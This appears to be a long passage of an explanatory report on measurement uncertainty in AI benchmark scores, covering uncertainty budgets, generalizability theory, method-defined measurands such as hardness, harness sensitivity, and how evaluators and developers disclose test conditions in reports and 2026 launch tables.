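With 5,000 tasks instead of 500, the task term falls to 0.65 points, but the total falls only to 4.5. Naming the harness removes the largest row and lowers the total to 2.8 without any extra computing. If she does both, the total is 2.0.

A total of 4.9 isn't yet an interval. JCGM tells metrologists to multiply the standard uncertainty by a stated coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3. The note on budgets in the VIM also asks for the *degrees of freedom*, which indicate how much data stands behind each estimate. Five harnesses give 4 degrees of freedom. A formula in the GUM's Annex G combines them with those of the other rows:

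ν = u⁴ / Σᵢ (uᵢ⁴ / νᵢ)

Here u is the total, and uᵢ and νᵢ are the standard uncertainty and degrees of freedom of each row. If only the harness and prompt rows have limited data, ν is about 8.7, and the factor for 95% coverage is about 2.3 rather than 2. The evaluator should therefore report 70% ± 11 points, or 70% ± 5.5 points if she names the harness.

According to the same note, an uncertainty budget should include covariances, and this budget sets them to zero. Zero would be wrong if she had run each harness with a different provider. The differences between harnesses would then include differences between providers, and the budget would include the servers' contribution twice.

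Each treatment of the harness gives a separate total. For the correction, suppose that in an earlier test on other tasks, this model scored 3 points higher with a reference harness, and that this difference had a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points.

| Treatment of the harness | Result (%) | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it open | 70 | 4.9 |
| Name the one she used | 70 | 2.8 |
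| Average over the five, which the definition lists | 70 | About 2.8 |
| Average over all harnesses like these five | 70 | 3.3 |
| Correct to the reference harness | 73 | 3.2 |

The 3.3 comes from treating the five harnesses as a random sample, so their average has a standard uncertainty of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. The result with the smallest uncertainty isn't necessarily the best, because a customer who will use another harness learns little from a precise score for the one the evaluator named.

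### Where the method strains

The law of propagation multiplies each uncertainty by the change in the result per unit of an input. This rate is undefined for a harness, which has no units and no values between, say, Claude Code and OpenHands. The sum of δ terms avoids the problem by expressing each harness's effect in points of score, but it can't predict the effect of an untested harness the way the rod's formula predicts the length at an untested temperature. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) finds that the VIM and the GUM give "negligible coverage" of nominal variables, whose values are categories. The paper is about systems that output categories, such as classifiers, rather than about categorical inputs.

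Interactions do more damage, because the sum assumes that effects add. Suppose two harnesses and two prompts give these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | 74 | 66 |
| Harness 2 | 66 | 74 |

An evaluator starts with harness 1 and prompt 1, which score 74%, and changes one thing at a time. Switching to harness 2 lowers the score by 8 points, and so does switching to prompt 2. Adding the effects, she predicts 58% for changing both, but the actual score is 74%. If she instead averages over the prompts, both harnesses score 70%, and she concludes that the harness makes no difference. She has to test all four combinations to see that the harness's effect depends on the prompt. With more inputs this soon becomes expensive, since five harnesses, ten wordings, three providers and three temperatures make 450 combinations.

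When a condition's effect depends on the model, an uncertainty budget for one model also can't be reused for another. The 4 points for the harness apply to one model, and the next may be more or less sensitive to the harness. An evaluator can't calibrate the harness once and apply the same correction to every model, as an engineer can with a micrometer and a batch of rods.

The remaining weakness is that the standard deviation of 4 depends on treating the five harnesses as equally likely draws from a population that nobody has agreed on. That population could be every harness on the market, counted equally or weighted by number of users. If the evaluator adds three slightly modified copies of the harness that scored 70%, and they also score 70%, the standard deviation falls from 3.9 to 3.0 points and the total from 4.9 to 4.1, although she has learned nothing new about harnesses.

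### A range or a standard deviation

The range avoids that problem because it runs from 64% to 74% with or without the copies. It also needs no weights and shows the lowest tested score. If the evaluator also lists the score of each harness, readers can find the score for the one they use.

The range between the best and worst scores tends to widen as the evaluator tries more harnesses. If harness effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected range is 9.3 points for five harnesses, 12.3 for ten and 18 for fifty. Laboratories that publish ranges therefore also have to publish the number of harnesses. An evaluator also can't include a range in the root-sum-of-squares calculation without assuming how the scores are distributed within it, and the highest and lowest scores are the ones most likely to be extreme partly by chance.

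A standard deviation combines easily with other rows and doesn't grow systematically with the number of harnesses. The evaluator can also remove run-to-run variation from it. If the observed standard deviation across harnesses is 4 points and each harness's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation due to the harnesses themselves is √(4² − 1.5²), or 3.7 points. Leaving the run-to-run variation in would count it twice, because the task row already includes it.

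A standard deviation suits inputs that an evaluator can sample, such as the wordings that customers use. For a handful of harnesses with no agreed population, the separate scores or their range are more informative. The evaluator could report 70% with a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points for the named harness, and add that scores across the five tested harnesses ranged from 64% to 74%.

### Generalizability theory

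Psychologists faced the same problem with human tests. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner, and a second examiner might rank the pupils differently. Classical test theory puts everything except the pupil's true score into a single error term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Generalizability theory separates that error by source, such as the question or the examiner. Lee Cronbach, who distinguished typical from maximum performance, set out the theory with colleagues in a 1972 book.

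The method begins with the *object of measurement*, such as the pupil or the language model, and the *facets*, which are the conditions that could have been different. The researcher then names the population of conditions to which the result should apply. In a *generalizability study*, she tests many combinations of conditions and estimates how much variance comes from each facet and each interaction. In a *decision study*, she uses those estimates to predict the uncertainty of evaluations that she hasn't run. For tasks, wordings and repeated runs, the prediction is:

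u² = σ²_task / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_task×wording / (NV) + σ²_run / (NVR)

N is the number of tasks, V the number of wordings and R the number of runs per combination. The formula divides each variance by the number of separate draws that the evaluation would average over. Suppose the four variances, in squared points, are 1,200 for tasks, 2.25 for wordings, 400 for the interaction and 500 for runs. With 500 tasks, one wording and one run, the task, interaction and run terms add up to 4.2, which is the square of the 2.05 points in the budget. The wording term adds 2.25, the square of 1.5. The table shows what happens if the evaluator can make 5,000 model calls instead of 500.

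| Tasks | Wordings | Runs | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1,250 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |

Repeating the same runs is the worst use of the money here, and the best plan divides it between tasks and wordings.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the method to language models. In one experiment, three judge models served as the instrument, classifying 141 replies to requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every reply eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls costing about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular replies was the largest component, at 44% of the variance. The wording contributed about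 4%.

In Messing's decision study, three judges with three wordings and no repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost of using one judge and one wording. He also estimates that a pilot of about 180 calls, costing less than a dollar, is enough to identify the largest component.

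Like NIST's GLMM, Messing's formula treats some factors as random and others as fixed. Tasks and wordings are random, because the benchmark's designers could have drawn or written others. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed, because they are "discrete researcher choices with no meaningful population to sample from". Averaging can reduce the variance from random factors. For fixed factors, Messing recommends reporting the sensitivity beside the score, much like the range of harness scores above.

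Other researchers divide fixed from random conditions differently. Hardy and colleagues treat harnesses as random draws from contemporary systems, which allows them to predict what more harnesses would add. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from a wider universe of common strategies. This choice is part of defining the measurand, and the data can't determine it.

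Hardy and colleagues also separate ranking from scoring, because a harness effect that all models share changes their scores but not their order. Suppose 12 of the 16 squared points of harness variance in the budget are common to all models and 4 come from interaction between model and harness. If an evaluator uses the same unnamed harness to compare two models, the harness adds √(2 × 4), or 2.8 points, to the uncertainty of the difference. If each model has a different, randomly chosen harness, it adds √(2 × 16), or 5.7 points. Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks in their main data set.

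They also used a decision study to plan spending. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the predicted reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and reach a reliability of 0.71. These figures concern the ability that all nine benchmarks measure, so they don't apply to an evaluation of only one kind of task.

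The same arithmetic applies to judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) models a score as depending on system, task, judge and run. It uses three runs of each combination because a single run can't separate noise from the interaction between system, task and judge. If a judge prefers one system's style on every task, adding tasks won't remove the effect on the scores. The paper puts the smallest detectable difference between two systems at about 1.96 × √2 times the standard error of one system's score relative to the others, which is 5.5 points when the standard error is 2 points.

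The estimates can be very uncertain when there are few conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks, and estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the data fit almost any conclusion about whether the ranking would hold under different conditions. Even with eight harnesses and twelve benchmarks, the predicted coefficient is only 0.51.

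The variances also depend on what the researcher includes and on the scale. When Messing replaced his judges with three leading commercial models, the share from disagreement about particular replies was 61%, and with three open models it was 28%. On the log-odds scale that the Rasch model uses, the 44% becomes 87%, because almost all the replies were safe and that scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A variance share from one evaluation is therefore a poor guide to the rows of another evaluation's budget.

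### Has anyone published such a budget?

No one seems to have published an uncertainty budget in the GUM's format for an AI capability score, with a row for each condition and a combined total, though one may exist. Messing surveyed 13 benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. Some, including AILuminate and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, report uncertainty from sampling items.

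Official bodies have taken up parts of the idea. A NIST report by Keller and colleagues splits variance between and within questions, but not by harness or provider. Two researchers from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's metrology institute, co-wrote *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes metrology as the foundation for estimating uncertainty from both random and systematic errors, and calls for more work on it in AI evaluation.

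Messing's decomposition comes closest, and an evaluator could turn much of it into an uncertainty budget by adding rows for the harness and the servers. She would also need to deal with systematic errors. JCGM assumes that a metrologist has corrected for every significant systematic effect she has recognised before combining the uncertainties. Generalizability theory estimates how scores vary between the conditions someone tested, so an error that all those conditions share doesn't appear in the estimate. For example, if a stored answer is wrong, every harness, prompt and judge that relies on it produces the same wrong mark.

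## How detailed should the definition be?

In the uncertainty budget for a score of 70%, specifying the harness cut the standard uncertainty from 4.9 to 2.8 points. If the evaluator also specified the prompt wording, provider and temperature, restricted the score to the benchmark's own 500 tasks and ran each task many times, the uncertainty would fall below one point. But the score would then describe only one model with one harness and one prompt, on servers that may have changed by the time anyone reads the report.

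### Deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable

JCGM ties the detail in a definition to the accuracy required, so an evaluator has to know how accurate the result must be before deciding whether the definition needs to mention the provider, for example.

Metrologists call this requirement the *target uncertainty*. The JCGM's VIM, which lists it as *target measurement uncertainty*, defines it as an upper limit chosen according to the intended use of the result. *Setting Target Measurement Uncertainty* (2018), a Eurachem leaflet for analytical chemists, points out that when a laboratory checks whether something complies with a limit, too large an uncertainty fails to protect the public, while too small a one may require needlessly expensive measurements.

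### Three readers of one table

Suppose that in each of a benchmark's 500 tasks, a system has to find a security flaw in a program. Evaluators test two current models and one from 2024 in three ways, and get these invented scores, in per cent:

| | Reference harness, unchanged since 2024 | Developer's own product, ordinary use | Best set-up found in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 40 | 48 | 55 |
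| Model A (2026) | 62 | 74 | 78 |
| Model B (2026) | 66 | 70 | 83 |

A software company wants to buy one of the two current products to check its own programs. The middle column is relevant here, and A leads by 4 points. The reference harness gives a better-controlled comparison of the models, but it would lead the buyer to choose B.

The buyer decides that choosing wrongly matters only if the products differ by 5 points or more. With a coverage factor of 2, the target uncertainty for the difference is 2.5 points. If one product succeeds where the other fails on 20% of the tasks, the 500 tasks contribute about 2 points of uncertainty, which leaves √(2.5² − 2²), or 1.5 points, for all other sources. A 4-point lead is too small to settle which product is better, but the buyer has decided that a mistake of that size doesn't matter and can choose by price.

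A safety team wants to know whether criminals could use either model to find flaws. The team considers a model dangerous at 90%, and clears it only if its best score is below 80%. If the standard uncertainty is 5 points, a model whose true value is 90% has about a 2% chance of scoring below 80%, which the team accepts. It clears A at 78% but not B at 83%. The reference harness would have cleared both easily. (The 10 points don't include a margin for the elicitation gap.)

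A researcher wants to know how fast models are improving. With the reference harness, A scores 22 points higher than the 2024 model, a gain of 11 points a year. If she compared the old model's reference score with the score of A's finished product, she would report a 34-point gain and attribute harness improvements to the model. To measure the yearly gain with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, she needs a standard uncertainty of about 2.8 points for each score, because the uncertainty of the yearly gain is √2 × 2.8 / 2. Errors that stay the same from year to year, such as those from a scorer that always misses the same few correct answers, largely cancel out.

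| | Fix | Average over | Target uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Product version, settings as sold, one answer per request | Staff's wordings, programs like the company's own | 2.5 points for the difference |
| Safety team | Criminals' access, skill, time and token budget | Possible targets, repeated runs of the best set-up | 5 points |
| Researcher | Harness, prompt, token budget, scoring rule, tasks | Repeated runs, and several harnesses if she can afford them | 2.8 points per score |

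The safety team should not average over harnesses and prompts, because criminals would use the best ones they could find.

The targets also determine how much detail each definition needs. Suppose the choice of provider contributes 1.5 points of uncertainty. That is less than a third of what is left of the safety team's allowance after the tasks' contribution, so the team can leave the provider out of its definition. For the buyer, 1.5 points would use up everything left after the tasks, so the buyer has to specify the provider.

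### When the method is part of the quantity

The share of SWE-bench tasks on which a model's change passes the stored tests is a method-defined measurand, a type common in chemistry and engineering. CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement standards in chemistry and biology, uses an ISO standard's definition, under which the procedure must be documented and widely accepted, and only results from the same procedure are comparable. One of the standard's examples is extractable lead in soil. The amount extracted depends on how long the soil stays in the acid and on which acid is used, since a strong acid dissolves more lead than a weak one.

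JCGM works through the example of hardness in the GUM. On the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a tool into a block of metal five times, and the operator averages the depths d:

H = (100 × 0.002 mm − d) / 0.002 mm

An average depth of 0.072 mm gives a hardness of 64. A written standard specifies the tool, the machine and how to operate it, and other standards define other hardness scales. Hardness has no unit apart from such a method.

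To keep results comparable, a country keeps a national standard machine. A laboratory makes dents with its own machine and the national one in the same *transfer-standard block*, a piece of metal of nearly even hardness, and corrects its readings by the difference. JCGM's data give this budget, in units of the scale:

| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Five dents in the sample | 0.20 |
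| Resolution of the display | 0.03 |
| Comparison of the two machines | 0.06 |
| Uneven hardness of the transfer block | 0.11 |
| National machine and definition of hardness | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 |

The row that combines the national machine and the definition accounts for about 80% of the variance. JCGM doesn't separate the two, but it does count an incomplete definition as a source of uncertainty, even though the written standard defines the quantity.

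CCQM accepts a method-defined measurand into its system of international comparisons only if the quantity falls within the committee's field, the method is internationally agreed, the reference is stable over time and doesn't depend on one material, and the method is the highest reference in its chain of calibrations. Acidity, measured as pH, qualifies, but moisture in grain does not because national oven methods vary widely in procedure and results.

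When a quantity's definition proves inadequate, CCQM recommends a narrower one. The Kjeldahl method for protein in food, for example, measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a conversion factor that depends on the food. If a sample contains 2 g of nitrogen, a factor of 6.25 gives 12.5 g of protein and a factor of 5.7 gives 11.4 g. CCQM suggests making nitrogen the measurand, which removes the disagreement about factors. But food buyers want to know the protein content, so someone still has to do the conversion, and the uncertainty of that conversion no longer appears in the laboratory's result.

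### Are benchmark scores like hardness?

A benchmark score can be a method-defined measurand if its procedure is complete and accepted by other evaluators. Few published scores meet both conditions. Four popular libraries run GPQA-Diamond with different default prompts, much as countries use different drying methods to measure moisture in grain. Procedures are also hard to keep stable, because companies withdraw models that evaluators use as judges, and outside software changes.

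The hardest requirement to meet is that the reference not depend on one material. Engineers can build a new hardness machine from the written standard, but nobody can rebuild a benchmark from a description after its answers leak, because the new tasks would probably differ in difficulty.

Evaluators could still use an equivalent of the transfer block. A reference laboratory would publish the score of an open model whose files never change, and evaluators would run that model before testing any others. If the reference score is 70% and an evaluator gets 62%, she should look for a fault, such as a token limit that cuts off replies. The comparison would be a good check on whether she had followed the procedure, but she shouldn't use it to convert scores between harnesses, because the 8-point difference may not be the same for another model.

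### Does every harness define a new capability?

If the procedure defines the quantity, 62%, 74% and 78% seem to measure three different capabilities of model A. This view is close to *operationalism*, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927. He wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009).

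Bridgman worked at pressures so high that existing gauges broke down, and he had to invent new ways to measure them. He was also impressed by Einstein's discovery that judging whether two distant events are simultaneous takes a different operation from judging two events in the same place. He concluded that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are, strictly speaking, two concepts and should have separate names.

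Philosophers raised two objections to defining a concept entirely by the method used to measure it, and both also matter for AI. Carl Hempel argued that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, one for each method, and lose the simple, unified account it aims for. Donald Gillies pointed out that nobody could ask whether the method is valid, which in AI evaluation would make every faulty test correct by definition.

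An evaluator can avoid both consequences by using the procedure to define the score but not the capability. Bridgman later admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Some psychologists in the 1950s treated operational definitions as provisional tools and used several for one concept. If a capability is a disposition, which covers what a system would do in many conditions, each harness gives evidence about the same capability, and evaluators can ask whether any harness is misleading.

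People can question a measurement even where the usual instruments fail. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood had kilns too hot for mercury thermometers, so he measured temperature by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 degrees for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. Daniell needed only ordinary knowledge of fires and metals to make this argument. Similarly, a harness that gives a high score to a script with no language model is a bad test of language models, regardless of its documentation.

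These replies don't show that scores from different harnesses always measure the same ability. Bridgman allowed one name for two operations if they gave the same results, within experimental error, wherever both applied. By that standard, evaluators have some reason to speak of one ability on benchmarks where different harnesses rank models in largely the same order, but much less on web browsing, where one analysis found that the rankings hardly agreed. His advice to keep separate names until someone has checked for agreement is sound, since it requires only an extra label, and a researcher who changes harness can check by running the old and new harnesses on the same models for a year.

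### Tuning to a locked protocol

Another weakness of the researcher's fixed harness is that developers know exactly what their models will have to do in it. Suppose A's developer trains the next version on many transcripts from the reference harness, and its score there rises from 62% to 72%. The researcher would report 10 points of progress, even though the model's average score with harnesses the developer has never seen rose by only 1 point.

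This can happen with a well-established method such as the Kjeldahl test. In 2008, Chinese investigators found that milk suppliers had added melamine, a chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, to make diluted milk pass protein tests. When nitrogen is converted to protein with a factor of 6.25, each gram of melamine counts as about 4 g of protein. A laboratory that reported only the nitrogen content would have been correct, but its customers would still have been deceived.

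Tuning a model to the reference harness is not always deceptive. If most people use that harness, a model that works better with it is more useful to them, and the 72% accurately measures how well it works there. The score is misleading only as evidence about other harnesses or the model's general ability.

An open protocol also allows tuning, because each developer can adjust the harness to the benchmark and publish the best result. Adjusting a harness is usually cheaper than training a model. There is therefore still a strong case for a locked protocol when comparing models, as long as someone also checks the models under conditions that developers can't prepare for.

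The researcher could define her measurand as a model's average score over a described family of harnesses, and draw new harnesses from that family each year after developers have submitted their models. Developers could still tune to the family, but only by making their models work well with many harnesses, which is closer to what users want.

This protection makes the scores less certain. The harness variance in the earlier budget is 16 squared points, of which 4 come from interaction. If the tasks contribute 2.2 points of uncertainty and the researcher uses four new harnesses a year, the standard uncertainty is about 2.4 points when she can rerun the older model with the same four, because the shared effects cancel. If the developer has withdrawn the older model, the uncertainty is about 3.0 points, and she would need six harnesses to meet her target of 2.8. She would also have to publish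 each year's harnesses after scoring so that others could check her results, and build new ones for the following year.

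## What do evaluators disclose, and what are they asked to disclose?

A researcher who publishes her harnesses after each year's scoring gives others what they need to check her results, but most published scores come with far less information. Since 2025, several official and scientific bodies have drawn up lists of what evaluators should state.

### What official bodies ask for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on its research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". They list open questions rather than rules, including how sensitive benchmark results are to the choice of prompt and which methods can distinguish best-case performance from average reliability. They also ask how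 evaluators should identify and quantify the sources of uncertainty in a set-up, which is the purpose of an uncertainty budget.

CAISI published its draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Other bodies were still citing the draft in July.

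The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks evaluators to "provide a precise and operational definition for what is being measured". It also asks them to record the model version, prompt templates, temperature, reasoning effort, provider, safeguards, number of trials and aggregation rule. The network notes that choosing between pass@k, a majority vote and the mean affects what the evaluation measures. It asks for the same scoring criteria for every model, but whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the evaluation's purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its best performance.

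Some of this advice makes scores less precise. The network suggests tuning prompts on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting the score on the remaining 20 to 30%. Scoring only a quarter of the tasks doubles the standard uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of tasks can keep a larger share for the final score.

The guidance doesn't cover agents, which use tools over many steps, and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents on harness design. The network says many of the practices also apply to agents, but this is still a large omission because the harness matters most for them.

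International standards are further off. In 2025, NIST published an outline of a general framework for testing AI, which it wants to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. NIST calls such documents *zero drafts* because it gives them to standards bodies as proposals that will probably change. It has also drafted templates for documenting models and data sets. Comments on these closed on 16 September 2026, according to *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, published by the civil-society project CADE. A third draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), concerns the real-world effects of AI systems and was open for comment until 6 October.

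### Reporting formats

Researchers have written reporting formats that evaluators can already use. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in developers' model reports. They consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria, each of which a report can meet at a minimum level or in full. The elicitation criterion requires at minimum a short description of the prompts, sampling strategy, tools and scaffolding. Full credit also requires the temperature, the limits on tokens or time and, if possible, example prompts. This criterion lets readers see what the developer did to elicit capabilities, whereas safety frameworks describe how much effort a developer should put into elicitation.

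*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a file format for results from any benchmark. Each file records who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings and how to read the metric, such as whether a lower score is better. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and replies. Unknown settings are marked as missing instead of being filled in with a default.

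Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built *Evaluation Cards* on top of these files. Their website combines the results with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags missing information. One flag shows whether a result includes the minimum information needed to rerun it. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed the similarly named *EvalCards*, a separate format for short summaries.

The table compares what the network's guidance and three of the formats request.

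| Condition | Network guidance | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards' rerun check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Left to other guidance | Scaffolding | Evaluation software | For agents only |
| Prompt | Template and revisions | Method, with examples if possible | Template | No |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings | Strategy and temperature | Temperature and related settings | Temperature |
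| Aggregation rule | Yes | Choice of statistic, number of runs | Metric, number of samples | No |
| Budget | Reasoning effort | Limits on tokens or time | Maximum tokens | Maximum tokens, plus other limits for agents |
| Tools | Left to other guidance | Yes | For agents | No |
| Servers | Provider | Execution environment, for agents | Provider or software | No |
| Scoring rule | Yes | Yes, including the grader | Type and range of the metric | No |

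Every Eval Ever has a field for each condition, but some fields are too narrow. For example, "maximum tokens" usually means the limit on a single reply, while an agent's score depends on the total number of tokens it may use.

A result can pass the rerun check in Evaluation Cards even if the evaluator doesn't disclose the prompt, tools or provider. Reuel and colleagues call the check minimal and use a longer list of 28 fields to judge how well each benchmark is documented. The rerun check is still stricter than most current practice, as is the proposal by Zhang, Xu and colleagues that nobody should compare agents without disclosing the harness.

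### How often the conditions are missing

Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the fields checked to see whether the evaluation could be rerun. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum number of tokens from 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators' results included 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers' results included none.

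These figures describe what reached the database, which Reuel and colleagues filled using file converters, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers. Temperatures that developers printed only in a PDF may be missing, so the true figure for developers is probably above zero. Some models also don't accept a temperature setting, so a blank field may not mean that anyone withheld information.

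When Batzner and colleagues gave each of 31 reporting formats equal weight, 23% of results included the temperature and 27% named the service that ran the model. When they gave each result equal weight, the service was missing or unknown in 98%, so the formats that contribute the most results must tend to disclose it less often.

People who read whole reports find more disclosure. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Usually two of them judged each evaluation separately, all three settled disagreements, and the companies could comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by an evaluation in at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report fully described its elicitation or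 gave an example question.

Developers also disclosed different things about the same test. For a test of practical virology knowledge, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have followed it. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reports probably disclosed less.

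### Launch tables from September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model with a table comparing it to its rivals. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) checks where the numbers came from. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. These four scores don't come from one controlled experiment, so they don't reliably rank the models.

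Three of the companies stated at least some of their conditions:

| Launch | Conditions stated | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Number of attempts on SRE-Bench, tasks used from OSWorld 2.0, changed settings for Claude on BenchCAD, Claude version in hacking tests | Several match Anthropic's published figures exactly |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Where each rival's score comes from | Rivals' own reports unless noted, and leaderboards |
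| Muse Spark 1.3 | Where each rival's score comes from | Meta's own tests, leaderboards and rivals' reports |

OpenAI's notes affect how its table should be read. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, reports that Astra scored 95.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, but that OpenAI ran the Claude models with modified settings. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to a footnote, the Claude scores on hacking tests come from Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safety classifiers active. Using Mythos makes sense for estimating best performance, because a classifier that blocks a request lowers the score, but a customer who buys Fable 5.1 should expect lower scores on those tests.

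Google has published separate notes on its methods for some time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, which covers a model released in February, lists pass@1 as the aggregation rule and "default sampling settings" for sampling. The sampling description is useful only to readers who can find out what the defaults were on the day of the test.

Marie noticed that OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four figures (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3) from Anthropic's table. He accepts quoting a published score if the source is clear and the set-up is the same, but he worries that a company may tune the set-up for its new model and then quote an older or lower-effort score for a rival.

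Two companies can also publish very different scores for the same model. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring, but neither table has enough detail to tell which.

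Some leaderboards disclose more. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the prompt templates and sets the temperature to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Readers can follow this rule, but under it two models in one ranking may have run at different temperatures.

### Why evaluators leave conditions out

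One reason for incomplete disclosure is commercial secrecy. Batzner and colleagues expect that laboratories may keep omitting the generation settings of proprietary systems. A harness can also be part of the product a company sells, and publishing it in full would help competitors copy it. The company could still publish the harness's name and version, so that readers could at least see when it had changed.

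Evaluators also omit details because reporting them takes work. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists duplicate what developers already write for model reports, and that evaluators have rarely adopted them. McCaslin and colleagues add that developers prepare these reports under intense time pressure. The workload is a better excuse for not running extra experiments than for omitting a temperature or a token limit. It is a weak excuse for those omissions because both settings are already in the evaluation script and software can copy them from the logs.

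Evaluators also have good reason to keep test questions private, since a model trained on them will score too high. For this reason, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In tests of biological or chemical knowledge, published details could also help someone cause harm. But evaluators who keep the questions private can still state how many there are, how they scored the answers and which harness they used. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary.

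McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators show any details they must keep secret to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print its statement in the report. The statement gives readers a reason to trust the score, but it doesn't help anyone else measure the same quantity.

Partial disclosure can show that two scores aren't comparable more easily than it can show that they are. If one table reports single attempts and another reports success within four attempts, a reader knows not to compare them, even if other details are missing. If both report single attempts, the scores may still differ because of the harness or the provider. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model that scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. A reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that the harness caused the difference.

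### Stating a condition and showing its effect

An evaluator who states a condition tells readers which quantity she measured, but they also need to know how much the score would change under another condition. OpenAI's report on o3 stated that the virology test used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Readers of OpenAI's report knew the format, but they couldn't have known that it might hide a 9-point difference. OpenAI could hardly have warned them, because SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the report came out. (OpenAI also used an early set of questions, which may explain part of the change.)

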